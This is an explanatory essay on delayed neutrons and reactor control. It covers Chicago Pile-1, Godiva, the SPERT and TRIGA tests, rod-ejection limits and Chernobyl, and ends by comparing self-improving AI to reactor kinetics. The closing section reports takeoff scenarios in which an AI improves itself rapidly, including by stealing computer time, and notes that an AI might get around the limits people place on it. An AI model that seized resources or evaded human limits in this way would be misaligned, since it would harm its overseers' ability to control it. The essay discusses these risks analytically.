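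Fermi's report lets us check the 16,000-fold rise. He estimated the pile's power from the radioactivity of an indium foil at its centre, at 2.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> watts for each count per minute. Three layers before the pile was complete, while it was still subcritical, the foil gave 12,400 counts per minute, or about 0.003 watts. This power came from short chains of fission started by stray neutrons from the uranium. Just before Weil's last pull, the pile was probably closer to critical and its power higher. A rise from 0.003 to 0.5 watts is about 175-fold, or between seven and eight doublings. A 16,000-fold rise to 0.5 watts would have had to start at about 0.00003 watts, a hundredth of the power the pile produced three layers before completion.

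If the power doubled every minute, the rise took less than eight minutes. A run of 17 or 28 minutes would require slower growth, which could have happened if part of the rod was still in the pile. Weil had been withdrawing the rod in steps of six inches or a foot, and the k of 1.0006 applies only with all the cadmium out. The most widely repeated figures for k, doubling time and duration are therefore inconsistent, and the actual k during the run is uncertain.

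This uncertainty does not affect the role of the delayed neutrons. With prompt neutrons alone, such a pile would have had a period of under two seconds at a k of 1.0006. Fermi credited the long times to delayed neutrons and found that they made the pile easy to run by hand. An operator could let the intensity rise for a few minutes, push the rod back to the critical position, and occasionally move it a centimetre or two to compensate for changes in air pressure. His team had built an automatic regulator for this job but hardly used it. Ten days later they ran the pile at about 200 watts, and stopped there to limit the radiation outside the building.

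### A reactor that pumped its precursors away

In most reactors, precursors stay in the solid fuel where they form. In the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment, which started up in 1965 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, the uranium was dissolved in a hot liquid salt that a pump drove through a graphite core and around an external loop. The salt took about 25 seconds to complete each circuit and spent roughly a third of that time in the core. Precursors that decayed in the pipes released their neutrons where they could not sustain the chain reaction.

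This meant that switching on a pump could take away some of the delayed neutrons. Prince, Engel and colleagues, in *Zero-Power Physics Experiments on the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment*, measured the effect at powers too low to heat the salt noticeably, so temperature could not distort the result. When the pump started, the control rods had to come out to keep the reactor critical. The reactor lost about 0.0021 in reactivity, roughly a third of the β of uranium-235.

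*Results of Neutron Fluctuation Measurements Made During the MSRE Zero-Power Experiment* describes a second method, which did not require moving the rods. Even at constant power, the number of neutrons in a core fluctuates because fission chains start and die out at random. How fast these fluctuations die away depends on the delayed neutron fraction. From measurements at 10 watts, the experimenters calculated that the effective fraction was 1.58 ± 0.21 times as large with the pump off as with it on. Circulation therefore removed between 27 and 44 percent of the delayed neutrons' contribution, which is consistent with the loss of about a third found in the rod measurements.

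The pump also narrowed the margin between critical and prompt critical. It didn't affect the prompt neutrons, so the reactor would still become prompt critical at the same rod position, but the rods now had to be further out just to keep it critical. This reduced the margin from about 0.0065 to about 0.0044 in reactivity. The remaining delayed neutrons also arrived sooner on average, because precursors with a half-life of under a second mostly decayed before leaving the core, while those with a half-life of 55 seconds spent most of their time outside it.

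Such reactors stayed stable despite losing these neutrons. An earlier molten-fuel reactor, the Aircraft Reactor Experiment of 1954, also lost delayed neutrons to circulation but ran very steadily. Its fuel expanded as it warmed, which pushed some of the uranium out of the core and lowered the reactivity. This effect of heat can also stop a rise in power that is too fast for delayed neutrons to slow.

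### Bursts from a sphere of uranium

To produce a burst, Keepin and colleagues deliberately took Godiva past prompt critical with a device that suddenly raised the assembly's reactivity to a chosen value slightly above one dollar. At about $1.10, power grew by a factor of e every 15 millionths of a second and peaked at nearly 10 billion watts, several times the heat output of a large power station.

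The period is what the prompt neutrons alone would give. In Godiva, one dollar was a reactivity of about 0.0068, so at $1.10 the excess above prompt critical was about 0.00068. The generation time was roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, because the neutrons caused fission without slowing down first:

period = 0.00000001 s ÷ 0.00068 ≈ 0.000015 s

The burst lasted only about three periods at half its peak height, so even the shortest-lived precursors, with a half-life of 0.18 seconds, had barely begun to decay by the time it ended. It ended because fission heated the metal and made it expand. A neutron is more likely to escape from a less dense sphere before it hits a nucleus, so the reactivity fell.

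The whole burst released about 0.1 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric kettle uses in three minutes. Delayed neutrons then sustained the chain reaction at a lower power until an automatic system pulled the assembly apart.

The measured shape of the bursts did not match the theory at first. The team suspected that some neutrons were leaving the uranium, bouncing off the walls of the building and returning a few milliseconds later. Adding two imaginary groups of delayed neutrons to the calculation, with periods of 1 to 10 milliseconds, removed the discrepancy. The team then repeated the bursts outdoors, with the assembly about ten metres above the ground, and the effect disappeared. A detour outside the uranium can therefore delay neutrons, just as the decay of a precursor does.

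### How heat ends the rise

A short calculation shows why the rise stops and what decides its size. It is a standard simplification that ignores delayed neutrons. Let P be the power and E the energy released so far. The reactivity starts at ρ<sub>0</sub> and falls by an amount b for each unit of energy:

ρ = ρ<sub>0</sub> − bE

Above prompt critical, the power grows in proportion to the excess of ρ over β:

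dP/dt = (ρ<sub>0</sub> − β − bE)P/Λ

Write x for the initial excess, ρ<sub>0</sub> − β. Since P is the rate at which E grows, dividing both sides by P gives the change in power for each unit of energy:

dP/dE = (x − bE)/Λ

Adding up these changes from the start of the burst, when both quantities are close to zero, gives:

P = (xE − bE²/2)/Λ

The power peaks when E reaches x/b, where the reactivity has fallen back to β and the reactor is exactly prompt critical. The core keeps heating as the power falls. By the time P returns to zero, E is 2x/b, and the reactivity is as far below one dollar as it was above at the start. Godiva began at $1.10, so on this model the burst left it at about 90 cents. That is still supercritical on delayed neutrons, which is why a person or a machine had to take the assembly apart.

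The total energy, 2x/b, does not depend on the generation time Λ. The peak power does:

peak power = x²/(2bΛ)

Making each generation ten times longer would make the burst ten times slower and its peak power ten times lower, but the core would release the same energy in total. If b were zero, only an outside change, such as inserting a control rod, could stop the growth.

Combined, the formulas also imply that the peak power should equal the total energy divided by four times the initial period, which is simple to test. For Godiva, the rounded figures give 6 billion watts, the same order of magnitude as the reported value of nearly 10 billion. A larger test in Idaho allows a closer comparison.

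### Tests in water

From the 1950s, researchers in Idaho built small water-cooled reactors to find out what sudden increases in reactivity would do to them. Scientists from Argonne National Laboratory repeatedly tested the BORAX-I reactor by quickly withdrawing a control rod. The water boiled and shut down the chain reaction, because steam is too thin to slow neutrons well. In July 1954 they ejected a rod to destroy the reactor. The reactivity reached 3 to 4 percent, or about five to six dollars, and the period was 2.6 milliseconds. About 135 million joules of heat melted much of the fuel, and a steam explosion blew the core apart.

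The SPERT programme continued this work with better instruments. *SPERT I Destructive Test Program Safety Analysis Report* describes a core of thin, highly enriched uranium fuel plates in an open tank of water. The experimenters began each test at ordinary temperature and ejected a control rod to add the reactivity in a single step. They started with mild tests and moved to shorter and shorter periods until the tests caused minor damage to the fuel plates.

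On 5 November 1962 the SPERT experimenters added about $3.50 of reactivity. *SPERT Project. Quarterly Technical Report, October-December 1962* gives a period of 3.2 milliseconds, a peak power of 2.3 billion watts and an energy release of 31 million joules. Dividing that energy by four times the period gives a peak of 2.4 billion watts, within about 5 percent of the measurement. On the simple model, heat reduced the reactivity from $3.50 to one dollar at the peak, and to about $1.50 below critical by the end of the burst.

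Roughly 15 milliseconds after its peak, the power had already fallen to about 5 percent of the maximum. The pressure in the tank then jumped to several thousand pounds per square inch in less than a millisecond and destroyed the core. The hottest fuel had reached just over 1,200°C, well above its melting point, and researchers later found no sign that it had vaporised. They attributed the damage to a steam explosion, in which molten fuel broke up in the water and boiled it almost instantly.

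Extrapolation from the milder tests had correctly predicted the nuclear burst, but not the steam explosion. The test before it had melted about 3 percent of the core, but the team could not tell from that result whether more melting would cause an explosion. Heat feedback had stopped the chain reaction as expected, but the heat already in the fuel could still do damage.

TRIGA reactors, which General Atomics developed in the late 1950s for research and training, can routinely go past prompt critical without damage. Their fuel mixes uranium with zirconium hydride, so much of the hydrogen that slows the neutrons is inside the fuel. When the fuel heats up, the hydrogen atoms vibrate faster and pass some of their energy to the neutrons. Faster neutrons are less likely to cause fission and more likely to leave the fuel. Because the hydrogen warms up together with the uranium, the reactivity falls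 before heat reaches the water. An operator can fire a control rod out of the core with compressed air, raising the power to about a thousand times its normal level, and repeat the pulse later with the same fuel.

The table's TRIGA figures are typical of ordinary research models, and some special versions reach much higher peaks. The BORAX-I peak is estimated from its energy and period.

| Reactor | Reactivity | Initial period | Peak power | Energy | What ended the rise |
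|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godiva | about $1.10 | 0.015 ms | nearly 10 GW | about 0.4 MJ | expansion of the metal |
| TRIGA | $2 to $3 | 3 to 6 ms | a few tenths of a GW to over 1 GW | roughly 5 to 20 MJ | warming of hydrogen in the fuel |
| SPERT I, final test | $3.50 | 3.2 ms | 2.3 GW | 31 MJ | heating and expansion of fuel and water, and steam |
| BORAX-I, final test | about $5 to $6 | 2.6 ms | about 13 GW | 135 MJ | steam and destruction of the core |

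Power in Godiva grew about 200 times faster than in the SPERT core, even though Godiva was only 10 cents above prompt critical, compared with $2.50 for SPERT. The growth was faster because Godiva's generation time was thousands of times shorter than that of the water-filled SPERT core. Yet Godiva released only about a hundredth as much energy, because its small metal core warmed up and expanded after relatively few fissions.

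These results also qualify the statement in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* that a reactor explodes if k goes 0.65 percent beyond critical. The damage depends on how far the reactivity rises and how strongly heat reduces it. A TRIGA pulse goes well beyond this limit and leaves the fuel intact. SPERT I and BORAX-I ended in explosions, but the force came from steam and was tiny compared with a nuclear weapon's.

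### Why the results do not carry over to every core

The safe bursts in these tests depended on b being positive and large, and b comes from different physical effects in different reactor designs. Most power reactors use fuel that is largely uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons very strongly at certain speeds. When the fuel heats up, its nuclei vibrate more, which widens the range of speeds at which they strongly absorb neutrons. This effect, called Doppler broadening, means that more neutrons are absorbed without causing fission. The highly enriched plates in SPERT I contained too little uranium-238 for the effect to help much.

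Later SPERT tests used uranium oxide fuel, which is closer to what power stations use. In a series on one such core, with periods from 1,000 to 10 milliseconds, Doppler broadening accounted for about 85 to 95 percent of the drop in reactivity by the time power peaked. Some of these tests also reproduced the pressure and water flow of a commercial reactor, so they are better evidence about ordinary power stations than the tests in SPERT I's open tank, though their cores were still much smaller than a power station's.

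How fast the neutron population grows can also depend on where the reactivity changes, even if the total reactivity is the same. Many cores are surrounded by a reflector, a layer that sends escaping neutrons back after a slight delay. The SPERT researchers calculated that when the change is inside the core, growth can be too fast for the returning neutrons to keep up. This can't happen when the change is in the reflector, because the extra neutrons have to come back from there.

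The experimenters also chose how much reactivity to add, and usually added it in one quick step. In an accident, something such as a rod still moving out may keep adding reactivity while heating reduces it, so the energy released can be larger than in a test that began with the same period. The original Godiva was unexpectedly damaged during planned work shortly after the delayed neutron measurements ended, and Los Alamos replaced it with a new assembly designed for bursts.

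In some cores, b is negative under certain conditions, so heat raises the reactivity. In a reactor that uses graphite to slow its neutrons and water only to cool the fuel, the water mainly absorbs neutrons. Boiling it away leaves more neutrons for the uranium. If this effect outweighs Doppler broadening, the growth rate in the equations above rises as energy accumulates, until the core melts, breaks apart or receives enough absorber from outside. Godiva had no water, and in the SPERT and TRIGA cores the water helped to slow the neutrons, so bursts in these reactors could not have revealed this danger.

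## How operating reactors stay below prompt criticality

Power station operators change power with a small fraction of a dollar of reactivity, rather than pulsing the reactor as TRIGA operators do. Designers also limit how much reactivity a fault could add. If a fault still takes the core past one dollar, the core's own heating has to stop the rise in power, because control rods cannot move fast enough.

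### Limits on the worth and speed of control rods

The worth of a control rod is the reactivity the core gains when the rod comes out. Withdrawing a single rod worth more than a dollar can make a critical reactor prompt critical. This happened in January 1961 at SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, when a worker lifted the central rod about half a metre by hand. The burst of power killed all three people on duty.

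Large reactors divide the job among dozens of rods. The NRC requires licence applicants to state the maximum worth of individual rods and how fast withdrawing them could add reactivity. A rod that is barely in the core adds little reactivity when withdrawn, so operators limit how deeply rods sit at each power level. In a pressurised water reactor, which keeps its cooling water from boiling, boron in the water makes most of the slow adjustments, so the rods can stay mostly withdrawn at full power. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which contains the safety analysis for one such reactor, describes an alarm that sounds when a group of rods nears its insertion limit. The operators must then add boron, which lets them pull the rods back out.

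Boiling water reactors rely more on their control rods. Operators withdraw the rods in groups and stop each group at set positions. According to the NRC, this limits how much reactivity any one rod would add if it dropped out of the core.

Rod speed has both a lower and an upper limit. DOE explains that rods must move fast enough to offset the quickest rise in reactivity expected in normal running, which usually comes from the loss of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. The upper limit makes an accidental withdrawal less severe. In the AP1000, rods move at no more than 45 inches a minute, or about 1.9 centimetres a second, so a rod takes nearly four minutes to cross a core about four metres high. The power supply allows at most two groups of rods to move out at once, and only in a set order.

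Accidental dilution of the boron is slower still. Westinghouse estimates that at full power it would add at most 0.000008 of reactivity per second. Even with a β of only 0.0044, adding a dollar of reactivity would take at least nine minutes.

### Alarms and automatic shutdown

During startup, operators watch how fast power is growing as well as how high it is. Many control rooms show this as a startup rate, in factors of ten per minute:

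startup rate = 26/T

where T is the reactor period in seconds. A common limit is one factor of ten per minute, a period of 26 seconds. With the six-group data for uranium-235, this corresponds to about 25 cents of reactivity, so an operator who keeps to the limit stays far from prompt critical.

Reactor power has sometimes risen faster than intended during startup. The NRC issued a circular in 1977 and a bulletin in 1979 about these short-period events in boiling water reactors, where withdrawing a control rod by a single notch could add too much reactivity. Plants responded with withdrawal patterns that reduced the reactivity added by each notch.

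If power rises too far or too fast, the reactor trips, or shuts down automatically. In the AP1000, four separate channels measure the neutrons at power, and any two can trip the reactor. One faulty channel therefore can't cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one. A high reading on just one channel is enough to block further rod withdrawal, which is a much milder step.

The AP1000 also has a trip that acts at very low power, which operators must block by hand during each startup once power reaches a certain level. If power climbs unexpectedly fast, they don't have time to block the trip, and it shuts down the reactor.

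Mistakes at low power are dangerous because the fuel produces too little heat to lower the reactivity. Westinghouse analysed a case in which control rods keep moving out of a critical core at a billionth of its normal power. Reactivity builds up while power is still negligible. By the time the fuel warms noticeably, power is rising so fast that an error in the trip setting hardly changes when the reactor shuts down. Westinghouse assumed that the trip acts at 35 percent of full power instead of the intended 25, and that the most effective rod sticks outside the core. It calculated that Doppler broadening in the fuel would limit the power until the other rods fell into the core, and that the fuel would not be damaged.

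### Why a dollar shrinks as plutonium builds up

One dollar is a smaller reactivity in used fuel than in fresh fuel. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which supplies a growing share of the fissions. A plutonium-239 fission produces less than half as many delayed neutrons as a uranium-235 fission.

The yields that Keepin and colleagues measured give a rough estimate of the effect. If 93 percent of fissions in fresh fuel occur in uranium-235 and 7 percent in uranium-238, which fast neutrons can split, a hundred fissions release 256 neutrons, about 1.82 of them delayed, and β is 0.71 percent. If the shares are later 50 percent uranium-235, 42 percent plutonium-239 and 8 percent uranium-238, a hundred fissions release 275 neutrons, 1.42 of them delayed, and β is 0.52 percent. These shares are illustrative, but the results are close to the values Westinghouse calculates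 for the AP1000's first load of fuel.

| Core | Typical β |
|---|---|
| AP1000, start of first fuel cycle | 0.70 percent |
| AP1000, end of first fuel cycle | 0.50 percent |
| Water-cooled reactor with only mixed-oxide fuel | roughly 0.4 percent |
| Fast reactor with plutonium fuel | roughly 0.35 to 0.4 percent |
| Plutonium-239 alone | 0.21 percent |

Mixed-oxide fuel contains plutonium from the start, blended with uranium. Its β is higher than pure plutonium-239's because uranium-238 and plutonium-241 contribute more delayed neutrons. The same is true of plutonium-fuelled fast reactors.

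As β falls from 0.70 to 0.50 percent, the period at a reactivity of 0.001 shortens from about 75 seconds to 50. Engineers allow for this by recalculating β and the rod worths for each new load of fuel. When they analyze accidents, they assume a lower β than they expect. Westinghouse used 0.49 percent for the start of a cycle and 0.44 percent for the end, to cover later cycles that begin with some used fuel in the core.

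Many plants that use mixed-oxide fuel put it in only part of the core, which keeps the average β higher than if it filled the core. Plutonium also absorbs slow neutrons strongly, leaving fewer for the control rods. This reduces the worth of each rod, so a rod that leaves the core adds less reactivity, but the remaining rods are also less able to shut the reactor down. Some plants add rods to compensate.

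### A rod ejected from the core

The most severe test of these limits in a pressurised water reactor is a rod ejection, in which the steel housing around a rod's drive mechanism breaks and the pressure inside the reactor shoots the rod out. Westinghouse assumes this takes a tenth of a second, about 2,000 times faster than a motor could withdraw the rod. The table gives Westinghouse's four limiting cases. The last column shows how the results change with the β calculated for the first fuel cycle. "Zero power" means the reactor is hot and critical but producing almost no heat.

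| Case | Reactivity added | In dollars, pessimistic β | In dollars, first-cycle β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of cycle, full power | 0.0037 | $0.76 | $0.53 |
| Start of cycle, zero power | 0.0065 | $1.33 | $0.93 |
| End of cycle, full power | 0.0030 | $0.68 | $0.60 |
| End of cycle, zero power | 0.0075 | $1.70 | $1.50 |

In both full-power cases, ejecting a rod adds less than a dollar of reactivity because the rods are already mostly out of the core. At zero power the rods sit deeper, and ejecting one can take the reactor past prompt critical. At the start of a cycle, whether it does depends on which value of β the analyst uses.

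The shutdown system is too slow to limit the burst. In NRC's *An Assessment of Postulated Reactivity-Initiated Accidents for Operating Reactors in the U.S.*, typical bursts after a rod ejection last 10 to 18 milliseconds, measured at half their peak height. In the AP1000 analysis, the rods start to fall 0.9 seconds after power reaches the trip setting, mostly because of delay in the instruments, and take up to another 2.47 seconds to fall. Doppler broadening has ended the burst before the rods begin to move. The rods are still needed to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down while cooling water escapes through the broken housing.

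The NRC's General Design Criterion 28 requires that a rod ejection neither damage the boundary that holds the pressurised water nor seriously hinder cooling of the core, but US rules do not require the fuel to stay intact. Westinghouse calculates a peak fuel temperature of about 1,800°C in the worse zero-power case. In the full-power cases, reactivity stays below a dollar, which keeps power growth slow, but the centre of the hottest fuel still begins to melt because the fuel is already hot when the rod is ejected.

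### How fast a controller must be

Suppose that a rod needs two seconds to take effect, and that reactivity stays constant until then. If τ is this response time and T is the reactor period, power grows in the meantime by a factor of:

e<sup>τ/T</sup>

The table applies this to the example core, with β = 0.0065 and a prompt generation time of 0.0001 seconds. It leaves out the prompt jump, which at a reactivity of 15 cents raises power by another 18 percent almost at once.

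| Reactivity | Period | Growth in 1 second | Growth in 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15 | 69 s | 1.5 percent | 3 percent |
| $0.46 | 15 s | 7 percent | 14 percent |
| $0.92 | 1.2 s | 2.3-fold | 5.3-fold |
| $1.00 | 0.45 s | 9-fold | 85-fold |
| $1.15 | 0.095 s | 37,000-fold | 1.4 billion-fold |

At a reactivity of $1.15, power would rise more than a billionfold before the rod acted if nothing else limited it. Even if the rod acted twice as fast, power would still rise 37,000-fold.

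Two kinds of delay have opposite effects here. The wait for precursors to decay is part of the growing process itself, and it gives the controller time. The time needed to measure the power, decide what to do and move a rod takes that time away. Well below prompt critical, the exponent in the formula is approximately:

τ/T ≈ (τ/d) × r/(1 − r)

where d is the average wait for a delayed neutron and r is the reactivity in dollars. Making d ten times as long cuts the exponent to a tenth, and making τ ten times as long multiplies it by ten. If both become ten times as long, power grows just as much before the rod acts. Well above prompt critical, d drops out of the formula altogether, but τ matters more than ever.

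Feedback from heat can also come late. In the AP1000, heat takes much longer to pass from the fuel to the water than neutrons take to multiply, so the warming water does almost nothing to limit the first surge in power. Criterion 11 of the NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix A* therefore requires that the prompt feedback in a reactor at power tend to counter a rapid increase in reactivity.

In "Respect the Unstable", a 1989 lecture published as Stein (2003), the control engineer Gunter Stein examined how fast a controller has to be. His everyday example is a broomstick balanced upright on a hand. A long stick is easy to balance, but a very short one is impossible because it tips over faster than a person can respond.

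Stein's argument rests on a result by the engineer Hendrik Bode. Feedback cannot suppress every disturbance. If it reduces the effect of slow disturbances, it makes some faster ones worse. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, so that values below 1 are improvements. For a system with a single growing motion that increases at rate p, Bode's result is:

∫ ln S(ω) dω = πp

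The integral covers all frequencies from zero upwards. Its right-hand side is positive, so amplification must outweigh suppression, and by more when the system grows faster. Real sensors and motors respond accurately only up to some frequency Ω, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. All the unavoidable amplification has to fit below Ω. Spreading it evenly gives the smallest possible peak:

S = e<sup>πp/Ω</sup>

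If the available bandwidth Ω is ten times the growth rate p, the controller amplifies disturbances by a factor of at least 1.37. If the two are equal, the minimum is 23, and a very small imperfection in the controller will make the system unstable. A better control program cannot avoid this, because the limit comes from the hardware. Stein recommends that Ω be at least ten times p.

For a reactor, p is one divided by the period. With a period of 69 seconds, Stein's rule requires a controller that responds within about 7 seconds, which ordinary rods can do. With a period of 0.095 seconds, the controller must respond within about a hundredth of a second, so a rod that needs two seconds is about 200 times too slow.

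The rule is stricter than a power station normally needs, because it applies to a controller that must hold an unstable system steady indefinitely. An emergency shutdown only has to work once, and heat feedback keeps most water-cooled reactors stable without help from the controller. But Stein adds that a controller with limited strength and speed can recover an unstable system only from disturbances below a certain size. After a larger one, the system will run away even if the controller pushes as hard as it can. This limit applies to shutdown systems too.

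The Chernobyl accident showed that feedback can use up the whole margin to prompt criticality before anyone responds. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), losing all the cooling water could add four to five dollars of reactivity. The shutdown rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, and at first their graphite sections could raise reactivity at the bottom of the core. During a test on 26 April 1986, the water flow fell and more of the water boiled. According to Nuclear Engineering International's timeline, operators pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40, and alarms for rapid power growth followed three seconds later. The rods probably added to a rise in reactivity that boiling had begun, and the reactor went past prompt critical.

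### What a long operating record can prove

Operating experience is strong evidence about things that happen often. Reactors start up, change power and trip many times, so a badly chosen rod pattern or an unreliable alarm tends to be noticed, as the short periods in boiling water reactors were in the 1970s. Operators can also measure some margins directly. In startup tests, they compare the measured worth of rods with the calculated worth, and Westinghouse reports that its safety analysis consistently overestimates the reactivity an ejected rod would add.

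Experience is much weaker evidence about rare accidents. If an accident happens at an average rate of f per reactor-year, the chance of none in N reactor-years is e<sup>−fN</sup>. This chance falls to 5 percent when f is about 3/N. Therefore, 10,000 reactor-years without such an accident rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about one per 3,300 reactor-years. The world's roughly 400 power reactors take about 25 years to accumulate 10,000 reactor-years.

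Even this calculation is valid only if future reactors run under the same conditions as past ones. Reactors of the Chernobyl type had been in service since 1973. Engineers discovered in 1983 that inserting the rods could raise reactivity, but the IAEA found a widespread belief that the conditions in which this mattered would never occur. Because the earlier years of operation had not included those conditions, they provided no evidence of what the rods would do in them.

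A system's survival also does not show that its margin was adequate. Stein describes the X-29, an experimental aircraft so unstable that no controller could meet the usual military stability requirements with the aircraft's hardware. It flew only because the authorities relaxed those requirements, and it completed 374 test flights without an accident.

The NRC's limit for rod ejections turned out to be too high. From the 1970s it was 280 calories of heat per gram of fuel, set to prevent fuel rods from breaking up and scattering hot fuel into the water. A 1980 review concluded that the early tests better supported a limit of about 230. NRC staff knew this but left the limit unchanged because they believed a real ejection would produce less than 100 calories per gram.

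Plants then began to keep fuel in the core for longer. Its metal cladding corroded more, absorbed hydrogen and became brittle. In 1994 a Japanese test reactor subjected a piece of such fuel to a sharp burst of power, and the cladding failed at 60 calories per gram and released fuel into the water. A French test that found failure at 30 calories per gram may have been flawed, but many later tests confirmed failures below 100. In 2020 the NRC replaced the old guidance with separate limits for different ways cladding can fail (Federal Register, 2020). In all that time, no commercial reactor had the kind of rod ejection the old limit was meant for, so the operating record did not show that the limit was too high.

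## The comparison between reactors and self-improving AI

Chicago Pile-1 entered the debate about self-improving AI through Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, was arguing online that November with the economist Robin Hanson about whether progress in AI could suddenly accelerate. He retold the story of the pile to show that a process can keep repeating the same step and still change its behaviour abruptly.

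### From a threshold to a delay

Adding one more layer of uranium or moving a control rod another foot changes k only slightly, but the neutron count levels off at a k of 0.9994 and keeps climbing at 1.0006. Fermi had calculated this beforehand. Someone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have had no warning. Yudkowsky mentioned that some neutrons arrive late, but his argument was about the ordinary threshold at k = 1 and did not depend on the delay. He left the "inexact analogy" to AI as an exercise for the reader.

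Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about the Fermi story. One commenter said that it suited Hanson at least as well, because Hanson, like Fermi, had a body of theory and a definite prediction. Another replied that Fermi had worked out a precise mechanism and tested it, whereas Hanson was fitting a rough trend to a few historical events. The second commenter conceded that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either, so the story showed only that a sudden change was plausible.

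In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave delayed neutrons a larger role than he had five years earlier. He asked how much an AI gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself, used k to illustrate the size of that return, and described three scenarios.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain takes far more work than the last. Suppose w units of work produce an improvement of log(w). An AI that puts in 1,000 units improves by about 6.908. If it adds that to its work and tries again, the improvement rises only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

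In the "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and AI gradually speeds it up, with no single system doing more than a small part of the research. Yudkowsky cited Hanson's prediction that the economy would double in a month to a year, and thought this would give people some chance to react.

An "intelligence explosion" corresponds to a reactor in which k is far above 1 for prompt neutrons alone. Yudkowsky called an AI "prompt critical" if it could reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, perhaps by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers. He argued from human evolution that such large returns were possible. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence did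 not seem to become drastically harder to improve. People have also never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains. In his scenario, by the time the quick improvements run out, the AI can design proteins that build molecular machinery, which it uses to make faster processors.

In a footnote to the passage on the pile, Yudkowsky wrote, "No argument by analogy is intended." He explained that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he was only starting with a simple process before moving to a complicated one. He therefore did not offer delayed neutrons as evidence about AI. He took from reactor physics the distinction between the total return on an improvement and the part that comes quickly.

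Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares drew a different lesson in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They emphasised how narrow the margin is between a reactor that works and one that runs away. The pile had no containment building and stood in the middle of a city, and they credited Fermi's understanding of chain reactions for the fact that it did no harm. They argued that nobody understands AI nearly as well.

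The historical record supports what they say about Fermi. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (Esposito and Pisanti, 2008) describes how he tested uranium and graphite in piles too small to sustain a reaction. He put a neutron source near the bottom and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. If it fell more slowly than it would from leakage alone, a large enough pile of the same material would sustain a chain reaction. The 1941 results showed that even an infinite pile would fail, mainly because of impurities in the graphite. With purer materials, the team reached a k of 1.04 in August 1942, not counting the neutrons that would escape from a finite pile. They also studied in advance how heat would affect the reaction. Fermi could therefore measure how close he was to the threshold while he was still safely below it.

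AI researchers have no equivalent test. On a companion page, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI lie. They point out that a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans have travelled to the moon. They say their case against building superintelligent AI does not require a fast takeoff, but they see thresholds as a reason to act early.

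In *Delayed Neutrons* (2026), Mark Pesce of the University of Sydney describes a cycle in which AI models write mathematical proofs, a computer checks them, and the checked proofs become training material for better models. He argues that institutions can still govern this cycle because parts of it are slow. Training a new generation of models takes months, building a chip factory takes three to four years, and people have to approve certain changes, such as making a test easier to pass. Pesce calls these slow steps the cycle's delayed neutrons.

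Pesce also thinks the slow steps in AI research are gradually disappearing. Researchers are developing systems that improve while in use, which removes the wait for the next training run, and companies that drop human approvals gain a competitive advantage. Pesce calls a loop that retrains continuously without approvals "a prompt-critical configuration" and wants insurers to refuse to cover it.

### Two claims about the pile

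Yudkowsky's 2013 report states that if k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the output of Chicago Pile-1 would have doubled every tenth of a second. Whether this is right depends on the pile's prompt generation time:

doubling time = 0.693 × generation time ÷ 0.0006

Yudkowsky's doubling time of 0.1 seconds requires a generation time of about 0.00009 seconds, which is reasonable for a water-cooled reactor. But as Esposito and Pisanti explain, neutrons slow down more gradually in graphite than in water and then travel for longer. A graphite pile has a generation time of about 0.001 seconds, so prompt neutrons alone would have doubled the output about every 1.2 seconds. Adding the delayed neutrons, using Keepin's six groups, shortens the doubling time to about 0.4 seconds. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore probably several times too short. His point still holds, because even output that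 doubles every 1.2 seconds rises far too fast for someone adjusting a rod by hand.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* claims that a reaction "explodes" if it goes 0.65 percent further, and physicists sometimes use similar language. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017), in a passage contrasting reactors with bombs, calls a system "explosive" if prompt neutrons alone bring k above 1. But TRIGA pulses cross that threshold without exploding, and at exactly one dollar the reaction in a typical graphite pile would take a little under a second to grow by a factor of e. A bomb has a prompt k of around 2.3, by Yudkowsky's figure, and its generations are roughly 100,000 times shorter than a graphite pile's. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a graphite fire or melted uranium if a pile is left running overnight, which is a more realistic picture of the danger.

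They also write as though a reactor gets closer to exploding as its power rises. But k is 1 at any steady power, so a reactor's power can rise a billionfold without using up any of its margin, provided that operators compensate for the effects of heat.

The width of the margin also doesn't carry over to AI. The counterpart of β is the share of improvements that come only through slow steps, and that share could be much larger than 0.65 percent.

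### Matching the terms

The table sets out the whole comparison. Some of the matches are Yudkowsky's or Pesce's, and others follow from the definitions.

| Reactor | Self-improving AI | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fission | An improvement that leads to further improvements | Fissions are alike, but every discovery is new |
| Multiplication factor, k | The average amount of further improvement that each improvement leads to | Nobody can calculate it from theory |
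| Prompt neutron | A gain that takes effect quickly, such as better scaffolding | "Quickly" can mean seconds or weeks |
| Delayed neutron | A gain that waits for a training run, new chips or human approval | The wait can become shorter |
| Precursor | A better training method that no model has used yet, or chips on order | People can hurry or cancel a plan |
| Delayed neutron fraction, β | The share of gains that come only through slow steps | Research can change this share |
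| Prompt critical | Able to keep improving through quick gains alone | There is no obvious line between quick and slow |
| Control rods | Limits that people place on the loop | An AI might find a way around them |
| Heat lowering the reactivity | Improvements becoming harder to find | Nobody knows how strong this effect is |

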